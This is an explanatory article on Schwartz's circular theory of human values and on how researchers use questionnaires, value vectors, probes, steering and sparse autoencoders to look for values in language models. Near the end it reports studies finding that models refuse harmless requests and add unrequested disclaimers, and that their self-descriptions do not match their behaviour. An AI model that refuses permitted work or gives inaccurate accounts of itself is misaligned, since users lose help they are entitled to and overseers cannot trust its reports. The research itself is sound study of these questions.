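# How psychological theories of human values are used to study the inside of language models

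## Schwartz's theory of values and where researchers look for values in a model

Psychologists use "value" to mean a broad goal, such as safety, success or the welfare of others, that a person treats as important across many situations. Several theories list the values people hold and describe how those values relate to one another. The most widely used comes from Shalom Schwartz of the Hebrew University of Jerusalem, who published its main statement in 1992. Another, Moral Foundations Theory, lists moral concerns such as care and fairness.

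Since at least 2022, researchers have used psychological theories of human values to study large language models, the neural networks behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. When these models give advice, rank options or carry out tasks, they often have to favor one goal over another. A model's answers to a psychologist's questionnaire are weak evidence of what it will do elsewhere. Since about 2025, some researchers have therefore examined the numbers that a model computes while it processes text, and tested whether any of them correspond to values such as security or benevolence. Schwartz's theory gives researchers a list of values to look for. It also predicts how those values should relate to one another, which most lists of values don't do.

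### Ten values in a circle

In *Basic Human Values*, Schwartz defines values as desirable goals that apply across situations, vary in importance and serve as guiding principles in people's lives. Because values apply across situations, they differ from attitudes and norms, which usually concern a particular action or object. A value's importance is relative to the person's other values. Nearly everyone cares to some degree about both personal success and the welfare of friends, but people differ in which they put first when they cannot have both.

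Schwartz derives ten values from three requirements of human life: the biological needs of individuals, the need to coordinate with others, and the survival of groups. Conformity, for example, comes from the last two, because people who live together must restrain impulses that would hurt others. In 2012 he and his colleagues divided the same range of values more finely, into 19. The table gives both lists in their approximate order around the circle that the next paragraphs describe.

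| Higher-order group | Basic value | Goal | Narrower values in the list of 19 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Openness to change | Self-direction | Thinking and acting independently | Thought; action |
| Openness to change | Stimulation | Excitement, novelty and challenge | Stimulation |
| On the border | Hedonism | Pleasure for oneself | Hedonism |
| Self-enhancement | Achievement | Success by the standards of one's society | Achievement |
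| Self-enhancement | Power | Control over people and resources | Dominance; resources |
| On the border | (none) | Protecting one's public image | Face |
| Conservation | Security | Safety and stability for oneself and society | Personal; societal |
| Conservation | Conformity | Restraint of acts that upset others or break rules | Rules; interpersonal |
| Conservation | Tradition | Respect for the customs of a culture or religion | Tradition |
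| On the border | (none) | Accepting one's small place in the larger scheme | Humility |
| Self-transcendence | Benevolence | The welfare of people one is close to | Caring; dependability |
| Self-transcendence | Universalism | The welfare of all people and of nature | Concern; nature; tolerance |

The values form a circle, so universalism, at the bottom of the table, is next to self-direction, at the top. Schwartz used a circle because pursuing one value has consequences for the others. Values that the same action can serve are next to each other, and the farther apart two values are, the more their goals conflict. Seeking personal success often brings authority too, so achievement and power go together. It can also get in the way of helping others, so achievement conflicts with benevolence. Seeking novelty undermines old customs, so stimulation is across from tradition.

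Two oppositions summarise the whole arrangement. Openness to change faces conservation, and self-enhancement faces self-transcendence. These four sectors are the higher-order groups.

Schwartz places hedonism on the border between openness to change and self-enhancement, because pleasure for oneself resembles both the search for new experience and self-interest. In practice, researchers often have to assign it to one group. *A Repository of Schwartz Value Scales with Instructions and an Introduction* (Schwartz, 2021) lists hedonism with the openness values in the text but puts it on the border in a table note. The choice affects results when a researcher compares pairs of values within a group against pairs from different groups. Hedonism and power belong to the same group if hedonism is assigned to self-enhancement, but to different groups if it is assigned to openness to change.

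The borders between all the other values are also soft. Schwartz compares the circle of values to the circle of colours, where each hue shades into the next and people divide it as they need. In 1992 he called his own division into ten values "arbitrary" and expected that a better one might replace it. The ten-value list combines concern for the stability of society and concern for one's own safety under "security". *Refining the Theory of Basic Individual Values* (Schwartz, Cieciuch and colleagues, 2012) separates them. In its data from Italy, Spain and Germany, people who cared about the stability of society expected immigration to have bad consequences, while concern for one's own safety did not predict that view at all. Some collections of texts that researchers use with language models add objectivity as a 20th value.

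The circular order also implies a pattern in how the values correlate with other variables, such as opinions. If an opinion correlates most positively with one value, its correlations with the others should fall step by step in both directions around the circle, reaching their lowest point somewhere on the far side. A list of ten values with no order would give no reason to expect this pattern. Schwartz illustrates it with more than 35,000 respondents to the European Social Survey, who said how far they agreed that gay men and lesbians should be free to live as they wish. Agreement correlated positively with universalism and hedonism and negatively with conformity and tradition.

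### How the circle came out of survey data

The evidence for the circle begins with respondents rating how important many specific values are to them. The researcher computes how strongly each pair of ratings correlates across respondents, then uses multidimensional scaling to turn the correlations into a map with a point for each rated item. The computer moves the points until items that correlate highly lie close together and items that correlate weakly or negatively lie far apart. The researcher then tries to draw boundaries on the map around the items that should belong to the same value.

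Schwartz and Wolfgang Bilsky used a method of this kind in *Toward a Theory of the Universal Content and Structure of Values* (1990). In samples from Australia, Finland, Hong Kong, Spain and the United States, they found the same seven types of value that had appeared earlier in Germany and Israel. In *Universals in the content and structure of values* (1992), Schwartz used evidence from 20 countries to report the two oppositions described above. In a later overview, he reported that samples from 67 nations support the structure. He also had local researchers in 18 countries add values they thought the list had missed. The added values fit within the existing ten types.

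*Measuring the Refined Theory of Individual Values in 49 Cultural Groups* (Schwartz and Cieciuch, 2021) is the largest single test here, with 53,472 respondents and 32 language versions of one questionnaire. When Schwartz and Cieciuch pooled the groups with equal weight, all 19 values appeared in the predicted order. They then compared each group's own map with the pooled one, using a coefficient for which 0.90 or more counts as a match. All 49 groups matched on the map's first dimension and 40 matched on the second, where Ecuador, Ghana and the Philippines clearly did not. Because each group was compared with the pooled map, the coefficients measure agreement among the groups more directly than agreement with a perfect circle. Still, a pattern that recurs in so many languages is unlikely to be an accident of one translation or one student population.

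The details hold up less well than the broad layout. Schwartz and colleagues (2012) found benevolence and universalism in the reverse of their predicted order in all 15 of their samples, which covered 6,059 people in ten countries. Schwartz and Cieciuch (2012), in *The number of distinct basic values and their structure assessed by PVQ-40*, found the same swap among 10,439 Poles. The swap disappeared in the pooled data of 2021, which came from a revised questionnaire, so the wording of the items probably contributed to it. Both values belong to self-transcendence, so exchanging them leaves the main oppositions intact. Hedonism lay closer to openness to change in only about two thirds of earlier samples.

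Critics have objected more to the number of values. Analysts have some freedom when they draw boundaries on a map, because lines may bend and Schwartz and colleagues let a region contain one stray item. Confirmatory factor analysis is stricter. The researcher states in advance which items measure which value, then tests how well that model reproduces the data. Under this method, the ten values are often not clearly distinct. *Comparing results of an exact vs. an approximate (Bayesian) measurement invariance test* describes several studies that applied it to the short questionnaire in the European Social Survey. They could distinguish only seven values and had to merge some neighbouring ones. A working paper, *Schwartz’s Theory of Human Values*, instead argues for 15 narrower values while keeping the circular order. *The Theory of Individual Values in the Chinese Population* reports that attempts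 to validate the theory in China have given inconsistent results.

Most of this dispute is less damaging to the theory than it looks, because Schwartz never claimed that the circle has ten natural divisions, and nearly all of it leaves the opposition between the four groups intact. But the human data cannot support a precise geometry. Drawings of the circle usually space the values evenly, but Schwartz and Cieciuch state that the theory concerns only their order, and the 2012 paper warns that two values drawn exactly opposite each other need not be the pair in sharpest conflict. This matters when researchers convert the drawing into numbers. For instance, *Steering Geometry* (Abootorabi, Saghafian and colleagues, 2026) places 20 values 18 degrees apart to compare the circle with directions inside a language model, although the theory does not specify even spacing.

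Schwartz's circle of values is a pattern across people. It appears because people who rate tradition highly tend to rate stimulation lower, and a researcher needs many respondents to see that. A language model that answers a questionnaire once is only one respondent, so a researcher looking for the circle in a model has to decide what to use in place of differences between people.

### Questionnaires and centred scores

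Schwartz developed two families of questionnaires. In the older one, the Schwartz Value Survey (SVS), respondents rate abstract terms such as "equality" or "wealth", each with a short explanation in brackets. The scale runs from −1 (opposed to my values) through 0 (not important) to 7 (of supreme importance). Respondents first pick their most and least important values, then rate the others. The format relies on people having already put their values into words, and it worked less well with adolescents and people with little schooling.

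The Portrait Values Questionnaire (PVQ) avoids abstract terms and never uses the word "value". Each item describes a person in a sentence or two, for example "It is important to her to have a good time" for hedonism, and respondents mark how much that person is like them. The six options run from "not like me at all" to "very much like me". Four express some similarity and two express none, because people seldom reject a value outright and the scale needs to make the finest distinctions among the answers people usually give. Schwartz compares the versions as follows. Reliability is measured by Cronbach's alpha, which approaches 1 when answers to the items for one value rise and fall together.

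| Questionnaire | Items | Format | Average reliability of the ten values | Samples in which all ten separated on the map |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SVS | 57 | Abstract terms | 0.61 | 30% of 49 |
| PVQ-21 | 21 | Portraits, two sentences | 0.57 | 79% of 71 |
| PVQ-40 | 40 | Portraits, two sentences | 0.64 | 44% of 97 |
| PVQ-RR | 57 | Portraits, one sentence | 0.77 | 80% of 90 |

The shortest version does surprisingly well in the last column, largely because its samples come from the European Social Survey and each has more than 1,000 respondents from a relatively rich country. Reliabilities are low partly because Schwartz deliberately chose varied items to cover the whole breadth of each value, and varied items correlate less with one another. The newest version, the PVQ-RR, is more reliable because it measures each of the 19 narrow values with three similar items. Reliability is still low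 for humility, averaging 0.47 across the 49 groups. The data from those groups also failed the statistical test needed to compare average scores between countries, so a gap between two national averages may reflect how people use the scale.

Some people give high scores to everything, and others give few high scores. Researchers usually correct for this by centring, which means subtracting each person's average score from each of their scores. For example, three invented respondents might rate four values from 1 to 6.

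| Respondent | Benevolence | Security | Stimulation | Power | Own average | Centred scores, same order |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 6 | 5 | 5 | 4 | 5 | +1, 0, 0, −1 |
| Ben | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 | 3 | +1, 0, 0, −1 |
| Carla | 3 | 4 | 4 | 5 | 4 | −1, 0, 0, +1 |

Ana's raw score for power and Ben's raw score for benevolence are both 4, but power is Ana's lowest score and benevolence is Ben's highest. After centring, Ana and Ben have the same priorities and Carla has the reverse. Centring also changes the correlation between benevolence and power across the three people from −0.14, which is close to no relation, to exactly −1.

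Real data show a similar pattern. Borg and Bardi (2016), in *Should ratings of the importance of personal values be centered?*, examined six samples and found that 76% to 100% of the correlations among the ten raw value scores were positive. People who rate one value highly tend to rate the others highly too, which hides the conflicts between values. Centring brought the points closer to a perfect circle. In a sample of 54,673 Europeans, it reduced the misfit of a strictly circular map from 0.101 to 0.045.

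Borg and Bardi nevertheless advise against centring routinely, because a person's average rating may carry information that centring discards. People who gave higher ratings overall reported a stronger sense of direction in life, with a correlation of 0.22. Centring also makes each person's scores add up to zero, so if one rises, others must fall. With ten equally variable values, the correlations between centred scores average −1/9 whatever people believe. Some of the opposition between centred scores therefore comes from the subtraction, and a negative correlation between two of them is weaker evidence of conflict than it appears. The subtraction does not explain the circle, however, which Borg and Bardi also found in the uncentred ratings.

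### Where a value could sit inside a model

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and predicts the next token. Nearly all current models are transformers, which are built as a stack of layers. For each token, the model keeps a list of numbers called the residual stream. Each layer reads the list, computes something from it and adds the result back. In a mid-sized model, the list holds a few thousand numbers. An activation is any number, or list of numbers, that the model computes as it runs.

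A list of two numbers marks a point on a sheet of paper, and a list of 4,000 numbers marks a point in a space of 4,000 dimensions. Much of the research on values relies on the hypothesis that a concept corresponds to a direction in that space. If so, moving the point along the direction for security, for example, makes the model's text emphasize security more, and moving it the opposite way makes the text emphasize security less.

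Each layer has a part called attention, which carries information from one token to another, and a feed-forward part, which works on one token at a time. The feed-forward part consists of thousands of neurons. Han, Lim and colleagues (2026), in *Dual Mechanisms of Value Expression*, write its contribution to the residual stream as a sum over neurons:

change in residual stream = Σᵢ σ(x · w_in,i) × w_out,i

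Here x is the residual stream as the layer reads it, after rescaling. Neuron i multiplies x by its input weights w_in,i entry by entry and adds up the products. A fixed function σ turns that total into the neuron's activation. The neuron then multiplies its output direction w_out,i by the activation and adds the result to the stream. Training fixes the output direction, so only the amount added changes from one text to another. Some model families compute the activation with a more complicated rule, but the sum has the same form.

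How would one find a direction for security? The commonest method is the difference in means. Han and colleagues collect a model's answers to many user questions and have another language model sort them into answers that express a given value and answers that do not. They average the activations over the tokens of each answer, then over all the answers in each set, and subtract one average from the other. The result is the value vector:

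value vector = (average activation when the value is present) − (average activation when it is absent)

Suppose the residual stream had only two numbers. Two answers that express security have the activations (3, 1) and (5, 3), which average to (4, 2). Two answers that do not express it have the activations (1, 2) and (1, 0), which average to (1, 1). The value vector for security is the difference between these averages, (4, 2) − (1, 1) = (3, 1).

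The subtraction keeps every difference between the two sets of answers. If the answers about security were also longer or more formal, the vector would reflect length and formality too. Han and colleagues average over many varied prompts to reduce this effect. Averaging removes quirks of individual prompts but not differences that run through the whole set, so the choice of texts matters a great deal.

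Once researchers have a vector for a value, they can look for the neurons that contribute to it. Suppose the vector for security is (3, 1) and a neuron has the output direction (0.6, 0.2). When the neuron's activation is 2, it adds (1.2, 0.4) to the stream, which points in the same direction as (3, 1). This neuron pushes the model towards security whenever it is active. Another neuron, with the output direction (−1, 3), contributes nothing to the vector because the two are at a right angle. A different approach ignores output directions and picks neurons whose activations are high on texts about a value and low on other texts. The two approaches may select different neurons.

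A probe is a simple classifier that takes activations as input and predicts a property of the text. In the two-number example, a probe could compute 3 × (first number) + 1 × (second number) and predict security whenever the total exceeds 9. The four answers score 10, 18, 5 and 3, so the probe classifies all of them correctly. Researchers normally fit the weights to labelled examples and test the probe on texts that were not used for fitting. If the probe passes, the activations contain information about the value, but the model may not use that information when it writes.

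Steering tests for an effect on the output. While the model is running, the researcher changes its activations by the rule

new activation = old activation + strength × vector

The answer with the activation (1, 2) did not express security. Adding the vector at a strength of 0.5 changes the activation to (1, 2) + 0.5 × (3, 1) = (2.5, 2.5), which raises its score on the probe from 5 to 10, across the threshold. A strength of −0.5 would give (−0.5, 1.5) and a score of 0. The researcher then lets the model finish its answer from the altered activation and checks whether the text has become more concerned with safety. If it has, the vector has a causal effect on what the model writes. Too large a strength usually ruins the text, so researchers try several strengths and layers. A successful result does not show whether the model relies on this direction when its activations are left unaltered.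 A better test of that is to remove the direction from the activations and see what the model can no longer do.

Many neurons respond to several unrelated things, so a neuron that is active on texts about tradition may also be active on recipes or computer code. The last tool, the sparse autoencoder, addresses this problem. It is a second, smaller network that researchers train to rewrite a model's activations in more readable terms. It learns a set of directions, usually many more than the activation has numbers, and rebuilds each activation as a sum of only a few of them. Its training rewards accurate rebuilding and penalises the use of many directions at once. A feature is one of these directions together with the amount of it in a given activation. If the set contained (1, 0), (0, 1) and (2, 1), the autoencoder could write the activation (4, 2) as 2 × (2, 1), with one active feature where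 the ordinary coordinates need two. A researcher then reads the texts on which a feature is most active and names it. The name is the researcher's interpretation, and a feature called "respect for tradition" may turn out to respond to religious vocabulary.

### What it can mean for a model to have a value

All of these tools can produce something labelled "security", and the label can refer to three different things. For example, a user might ask a chatbot whether to leave a steady job to join a start-up.

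In the weakest sense, called value understanding, the model recognises the value. For example, it can tell that the writer of a reply full of warnings about lost income and health insurance cares about security. A model needs this ability to follow ordinary conversation, but it can recognise the desire for power in a tyrant's speech without leaning towards power in its own answers.

A model can also express the value when told to. A chatbot's operator can give it a standing instruction, called a system prompt, to put security first, and its replies will then focus on savings and stable pay. Han and colleagues call this prompted value expression. This shows that the model can write about security when instructed to, and the model would presumably write about adventure just as readily if the instruction changed.

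In the strongest sense, the model favours the value unprompted. With no instruction about values, it recommends the steady job, and it also favours safety in many other questions where safety competes with something else. This is value orientation, which is what most people would mean by saying that a model has values. Han and colleagues study something close to it, which they call intrinsic value expression, meaning what a model expresses as a result of its training. They leave the system prompt empty and look at the answers. That removes one source of pressure, but the user's question can still invite a particular value. For example, a question about burglar alarms will lead almost any model to express security.

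Researchers can compute a difference in means from texts by human writers who hold a value, from answers a model gives under instruction, or from answers it gives without instruction. The result is always a list of numbers of the same length, and it does not indicate which kind of material it came from.

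## What a model's answers to questionnaires and moral choices can show

Researchers gave language models psychologists' questionnaires before they began searching activations for values, and they still use them. The method takes few resources and allows direct comparison with tens of thousands of human respondents. How much the answers show depends on what produces them and whether the model's other behaviour is consistent with them.

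### Putting the questionnaire to a model

In *Do LLMs Have Consistent Values?*, Rozen, Bezalel and colleagues (2025) gave six models the PVQ-RR, the version of Schwartz's questionnaire that measures 19 narrow values with three short portraits each. One portrait describes a person who thinks it is important to care for the people close to them. The researchers asked each model to rate how closely each person resembles "you" on the usual six-point scale, and to give only the numbers. They put all 57 portraits in one prompt, so the model gave all its ratings in a single conversation.

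A model's answers are scored the same way as a person's. Suppose a model rates the three portraits for caring at 6, 5 and 6, an average of 5.67, and its average over all 57 portraits is 4.20. Its centred score for caring is 5.67 − 4.20 = +1.47.

When a questionnaire asks about "you", a model can answer as the chatbot its developer trained it to be, as a typical person filling in a form, or as any character the prompt describes, whereas a human respondent knows whom the word refers to. When Rozen and colleagues gave GPT-4 the bare questionnaire, it ranked obeying rules first among the 19 values and caring for close others 18th. People on average rank obeying rules 16th and caring for close others first. When the researchers told the same model to answer as a person with some particular value, and averaged the answers over many such people, benevolence rose to the top three and dominance fell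 to last place.

Smaller changes also affect the results, though less consistently. In *Knowing But Not Doing*, Huang, Qin and colleagues (2026) had five language models each rewrite the instructions for the 40-item PVQ, then gave every version to ten models, shuffling the items each time. Across the five wordings, the standard deviation of a value's score averaged 9.3% of its mean, compared with 2.5% for choices between actions in everyday dilemmas. Questionnaire scores appear to depend more on phrasing, although the two percentages are only roughly comparable because a rating scale that starts at 1 has no true zero. Rozen and colleagues, however, found no significant difference when they gave the Llama models the portraits one at a time instead of all together.

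*An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (Contreras, 2026) cites earlier experiments in which models' answers to personality questionnaires changed with the order of the options. In others, models tended to agree with whatever statement they read and to give answers that make the respondent look good. Centring removes most of the effect of agreement on PVQ scores, because every portrait describes someone who holds the value, so agreement raises all the scores together. The tendency to give admirable answers raises benevolence scores and lowers power scores, and centring does not remove that difference.

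Changing the question format can completely change how models rank. Contreras tested 25 models for the same behavioural tendencies, using both statements to agree or disagree with and short scenarios with four options. The two formats produced almost unrelated rankings of the models, with an average correlation of −0.07.

### Does one conversation resemble one person?

Because the circle appears only across many respondents, Rozen and colleagues ran each prompt 300 times and treated each conversation as one respondent. They did this at two temperatures. Temperature controls how randomly the model picks its next token, and at temperature 0 the model almost always picks the most likely one.

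They compared five prompts. The first was the questionnaire alone. In the second, they told the model to answer as someone with a given title and surname, and in the third, as someone of a given age, gender, occupation and hobby. In the fourth, the model wrote a character sketch of two or three sentences and then answered as that character. In the fifth, which they call the Value Anchor, they told it to answer as a person with one stated priority, such as protecting the natural environment. They took the wording of these priorities from a different questionnaire so that the prompt never repeated a PVQ item.

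For each prompt, the researchers correlated the 19 scores across the 300 conversations and used multidimensional scaling to draw a map. They then rotated and shifted the map to match one from 53,472 human respondents as closely as possible, and added up the squared distances between corresponding points, so that a total of 0 would mean the maps were identical.

| Prompt | Misfit to the human map, lowest to highest across models and temperatures |
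|---|---|
| Questionnaire alone | 0.42 to 0.92 |
| Title and surname | 0.12 to 0.71 |
| Age, gender, occupation and hobby | 0.15 to 0.75 |
| Character sketch | 0.22 to 0.58 |
| Value Anchor | 0.10 to 0.23 |

The bare questionnaire fails largely because the conversations hardly differ. The models also gave inconsistent ratings to portraits that measure the same value. The Value Anchor gave the best fit in ten of the twelve combinations of model and temperature. At the higher temperature, it tied with the character sketch for GPT-4 and did slightly worse than the demographic prompt for the largest Gemma model.

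How does naming one priority produce a whole circle? Rozen and colleagues lined up the scores by their distance from the named value. The named value scored highest, its neighbours on the circle scored nearly as high, and the scores fell further with distance. In every model except the smaller Gemma, the curve looked like a wave. An idealised version shows why that is enough. Let θᵢ be the angle of value i on the circle, and suppose that a respondent anchored on value a gives it the score

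score of value i = cos(θᵢ − θₐ)

If the anchors are spread evenly around the circle, the correlation between values i and j across respondents works out as

correlation = cos(θᵢ − θⱼ)

The correlation is 1 for a value with itself, 0 for two values a quarter of the circle apart, and −1 for opposite values. A map drawn from these correlations is a perfect circle. A model can therefore produce this circle just by learning which priorities go together in a person and applying that pattern when it role-plays one.

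The models' answers show considerable knowledge, since no prompt stated that someone devoted to nature would care little for dominance. Rozen and colleagues conclude that the models have an implicit understanding of how human values are organised. But the circle comes from differences between respondents, and the researchers introduced those differences when they chose the anchors. At temperature 0 there is hardly any other source of difference. The experiment therefore gives little evidence of what a model favours when nobody assigns it a character.

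The average ranking of values is harder to explain by the anchors alone. In the idealised version, the anchors' effects cancel out because each value is close to some anchors and far from others. But under the Value Anchor prompt, the models' average rankings correlated between 0.75 and 0.85 with the human ranking, so something besides the anchors raises benevolence and lowers power. It could be the model's knowledge of what most people say they value, or its own tendency to favour some values over others, and a questionnaire can't separate the two. All six models date from 2023 or 2024, so the exact figures may not hold for current ones.

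### Recognising a value and favouring it

Su, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding How Value Neurons Shape the Generation of Specified Values in LLMs*, object to questions with fixed answers more generally. Citing Yao and colleagues (2025), they argue that yes/no and multiple-choice judgments mostly reveal whether a model understands a value, and little about whether it leans towards that value. Their example from the PVQ is a portrait of a woman who wants a lot of money and expensive things. A model can rate this portrait without the rating reflecting anything about how it would treat money when giving advice.

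The objection matters for searches inside a model because neurons that respond while the model makes such judgments may be neurons for recognising a value. Su and colleagues still use the 40-item PVQ as one of the checks on their results.

Their argument does not distinguish a question's format from what it asks. Huang and colleagues' experiment helps separate the two because it uses the same multiple-choice options with different instructions. They collected 3,000 Reddit posts in which people asked for advice about work, money, education, relationships or ethics. For each post, GPT-4o and Qwen-2.5 each wrote ten possible actions, one for every value on Schwartz's list. The researchers divided the 20 actions into five questions, each with four options that represented different values.

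To test understanding, the prompt in one condition named a value and told the model to pick the action that best fitted it. Four models averaged 88.7% correct, where guessing would give 25%. In a second condition, the prompt told the model to answer as a person who strongly holds the value. Accuracy fell for all four models, and most for Gemini-2.5-Pro, which lost 3.9% on average and 6.6% for the value of achievement. Accuracy dropped by as much as 10% even on questions that a model had answered correctly in the first condition. In a third condition, the prompt named no value and the model chose what to do.

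The multiple-choice format alone therefore does not determine what a question measures. Su and colleagues' objection applies fully to questions that ask for a judgment about a value. It applies less to the third condition, where knowing what each option stands for does not tell the model which to choose. Huang and colleagues interpret the drop in the second condition as reluctance to play a role, but it may occur because the best answer in character is sometimes an option written for another value. A person who strongly values achievement, for example, still has reasons to pay off a debt or visit a sick parent.

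Free choices are also hard to interpret, because the options may differ in quality as well as in the values they express. Every pair of the ten models correlated at 0.99 or 1.00 in how often they chose each of the ten values, and the average of 47 human participants correlated with the models at 0.99. Huang and colleagues take the agreement among models as a sign that training has led them to the same values. But if actions written to express power tend to sound like bad advice, sensible advisers will avoid them even if their values differ. To test this, researchers could ask people who have not seen the value labels to rate how sensible each option sounds, then check how well those ratings predict the choices.

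### Understanding is itself imperfect

People who argue that models understand values without sharing them usually assume the understanding. *Which Values Do LLMs Confuse?* (Chetvergov, Ukolov and colleagues, 2026) measured it with 1,000 short Russian texts, 100 for each of the ten values. For example, a text stating that people must study and gain knowledge on their own is labelled self-direction. Each model named the value that each text most clearly expressed, then a second and third candidate. The researchers tested 21 models and pooled the results of the 20 that reliably produced usable answers.

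The first answer was correct in 68.3% of cases, and the correct value was among the three candidates in 89.2%. The best model, Gemma-4-26B, got 85.9% right on its first answer. The figures are lower than in Huang and colleagues' test, partly because the models chose among ten labels instead of four and partly because nobody had written these texts to express a particular value.

The mistakes follow the circle. Neighbouring values account for 50.9% of the errors, where 24.4% would be expected if each model kept its habits of over- and underusing certain labels but otherwise erred at random. Opposite values account for only 6.4%. Many confusions also run mainly in one direction:

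| Correct value | Wrong answer | Share of texts | Share for the reverse mistake |
|---|---|---|---|
| Universalism | Benevolence | 29.5% | 2.9% |
| Conformity | Security | 16.5% | 1.9% |
| Tradition | Conformity | 13.7% | 2.3% |
| Stimulation | Hedonism | 18.2% | 14.5% |

In the first row, models mistook a demand for equal treatment of everyone for kindness towards particular people. Overall, they recognised universalism in less than half of the texts that expressed it. Results varied a great deal between models. One version of Qwen labelled 80% of the universalism texts as benevolence. Of SOLAR-10.7B and Granite-3.3-8B, one mistook hedonism for stimulation and the other did the reverse.

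These scores can be compared with human performance. Two people labelled every text, and they chose the same value for only 62.4% of them. The labels counted as correct came from two language models, one of them specialised in values, and a single human judgment matched those labels 78.1% of the time. Gemma-4-26B did better than the typical annotator, although a model has an advantage when other models supply the correct labels. On the 611 texts where both people confirmed the label, pooled accuracy rose only to 70.6%. The human annotators also had a guide with definitions and examples, while the models saw only the names of the values.

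The texts were also relatively clear cases. The two labelling models agreed on only about a third of the 43,165 candidates that both had read, and the researchers selected the highest-scoring texts from that third. People and models would probably both do worse on ordinary writing.

Which values get mistaken for which matters most when studying values inside models, because researchers often have one language model sort texts or answers by value before they compute a value vector. If that model labels a third of the universalism examples as benevolence, the two vectors will look more alike than they should. Comparisons between the four higher-order groups are safer, because universalism and benevolence belong to the same group, as do conformity, security and tradition.

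### Stated values and chosen actions

In *Mind the Value-Action Gap*, Shen, Clark and Mitra (2025) tested whether a model that understands a value and rates it as important also chooses accordingly. They used 132 scenarios, each combining one of 12 countries with one of 11 topics, such as health, work or religion. For each scenario, they had a language model write two actions for each of 56 values from Schwartz's work, such as loyalty, wealth and social power. One action expressed the value and the other went against it, for a total of 14,784 actions.

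Seven models then did two separate tasks. First they stated how much they agreed with the value in that scenario, either directly or by comparing themselves with a portrait. Then they chose between the two actions. Each task used eight versions of the prompt, and the researchers averaged the answers and reduced them to "agree" or "disagree". This produced 7,392 pairs of answers per model. The share of pairs that did not match ranged from 14% (GPT-4o) to 19% (GPT-3.5-turbo).

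Shen and colleagues put more weight on another measure, the F1 score, which makes the models look much worse. With "disagree" as the outcome to detect, it is

F1 = 2 × (pairs that reject the value twice) / [2 × (pairs that reject it twice) + mismatched pairs]

The F1 formula leaves out pairs in which the model endorses the value twice, although these make up most of the data. GPT-4o-mini had an F1 of 0.564 and 1,144 mismatches, which implies about 740 double rejections and 5,500 double endorsements. GPT-3.5-turbo had an F1 of 0.179. Shen and colleagues note that random answers would score about 0.3 here, so a score near 0.5 is above chance.

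It is clearer to compare each model's mismatch rate with the rate expected if its two answers were unrelated. Given how often GPT-4o-mini rejected values in each task, the expected rate is about 29% of pairs, and the actual rate was 15%. For GPT-3.5-turbo, the figures are about 22% and 19%. GPT-4o-mini's statements were thus a fair guide to its choices, while GPT-3.5-turbo's were nearly useless as a guide, mainly because it picked the action expressing the value almost every time.

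Some mismatches probably come from flaws in the actions themselves. In one published example, a model rejects social power at work in India and then chooses to delegate tasks and hold a team to its deadlines, as many managers who dislike power would. When 27 annotators with relevant cultural backgrounds checked 90 of the actions, they judged 88% correct, so the share of doubtful actions is not much smaller than the share of mismatches. The differences between countries are more interesting, because a questionnaire without a setting would not show them. GPT-4o-mini's F1 was 0.67 for the United States and 0.47 for the Philippines, and Llama-3.3-70B's was 0.51 for the United States and 0.30 for Uganda.

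Huang and colleagues made the comparison with ten values and a human control group. For each model, they correlated its centred PVQ score for each value with that value's share of its free choices in the Reddit dilemmas. The correlation averaged 0.32, but with only ten points this is very uncertain, with a 95% interval from about −0.4 to 0.8. The comparison between models gives firmer evidence. On the PVQ, Gemini had an average correlation of 0.70 with the other models, while all other pairs exceeded 0.85. In the dilemmas, Gemini was indistinguishable from the rest, so its unusual questionnaire answers did not predict unusual choices.

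### People show a gap too

Psychologists have long documented a gap between stated values and conduct in people too, especially in research on the environment, which many people say they care about but do little to protect. Huang and colleagues' participants completed the 40-item PVQ and then responded to about 110 of the dilemmas. The correlation between the two was 0.41, compared with 0.32 for the models, but with only ten values this difference is not meaningful.

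The reply rebuts the charge that models are unusually hypocritical. A low correlation between questionnaire answers and choices can also arise without hypocrisy, because general priorities explain only part of what anyone does in a particular case. For example, the PVQ measures how important security is in general, but a dilemma about unpaid debts makes the secure option attractive to almost everyone.

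The comparison with people gives less support to using the questionnaire to predict what models do. Human participants differed widely, with correlations between pairs of people ranging from −0.79 to 0.98, so the questionnaire had differences to detect. Decades of research also connect people's scores to their opinions and behaviour. The ten models barely differed in their choices, and no comparable body of research exists for models' PVQ scores. The gap between stated values and choices may also have different causes in models. People fall short of their stated values because of habit, temptation and the sacrifices involved, none of which applies when a model selects an answer on a form.

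### When the questionnaire is designed for models

Questionnaires may fail with models because they ask about human concerns. Contreras tested this by writing a questionnaire about things models do, such as refusing harmless requests, adding disclaimers or agreeing too readily with the user. The study measures these behavioural traits rather than Schwartz's values, so it bears on values only indirectly. Its strength is that it compares models' answers with their behaviour in open-ended writing, rather than with their choices between prepared options.

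Contreras gave 300 items to 25 models from 17 developers, 30 times each. Of the 300 items, 240 were plain statements. A factor analysis, which groups items whose scores rise and fall together across models, sorted 100 of these statements into five traits. The questionnaire was excellent by the usual internal standards, because items for the same trait agreed closely (Cronbach's alpha of at least 0.93) and a model's scores hardly changed from run to run.

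For the comparison, the 25 models answered 20 everyday prompts five times each, producing 2,500 texts. A group of 151 people rated a sample of 300 on the five traits. Three LLM judges, which are language models that score other models' output, rated all 2,500. The correlations below are across the 25 models, so they show whether models with more cautious self-descriptions, for example, also write texts that people rate as more cautious.

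| Trait | What a high score means | Self-description and human ratings | LLM judges and human ratings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Responsiveness | Adapts to the user and engages | 0.18 | 0.59 |
| Deference | Stays within the request, withholds judgment | −0.10 | 0.25 |
| Guardedness | Is cautious, refuses ambiguous requests | −0.14 | 0.63 |
| Boldness | Is original, confident and opinionated | 0.10 | 0.55 |
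| Verbosity | Adds preambles, disclaimers and offers | 0.40 | 0.53 |
| Average | | 0.09 | 0.51 |

The average correlation of 0.09 has a 95% interval from −0.07 to 0.18. Noise in the human ratings lowers the correlations, but it cannot explain most of the gap. With that noise, even a perfect questionnaire could have reached only about 0.55 to 0.78, depending on the trait, and four of the five traits fell far short of that. Guardedness is the most informative example because its human ratings were the most reliable. Claude Opus 4.6's answers placed it well below the average model in guardedness, but people rated it slightly above average. Llama 4 Maverick's answers placed it near the average, but people rated it very guarded.

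Verbosity came closest to agreement. Its correlation was 0.71 after a correction for noise, but with only 25 models, the uncorrected correlation could be anywhere from −0.18 to 0.70. Self-described verbosity did not predict how many words a model wrote (correlation 0.12), so whatever it measures is closer to how padded the writing seems than to how long it is.

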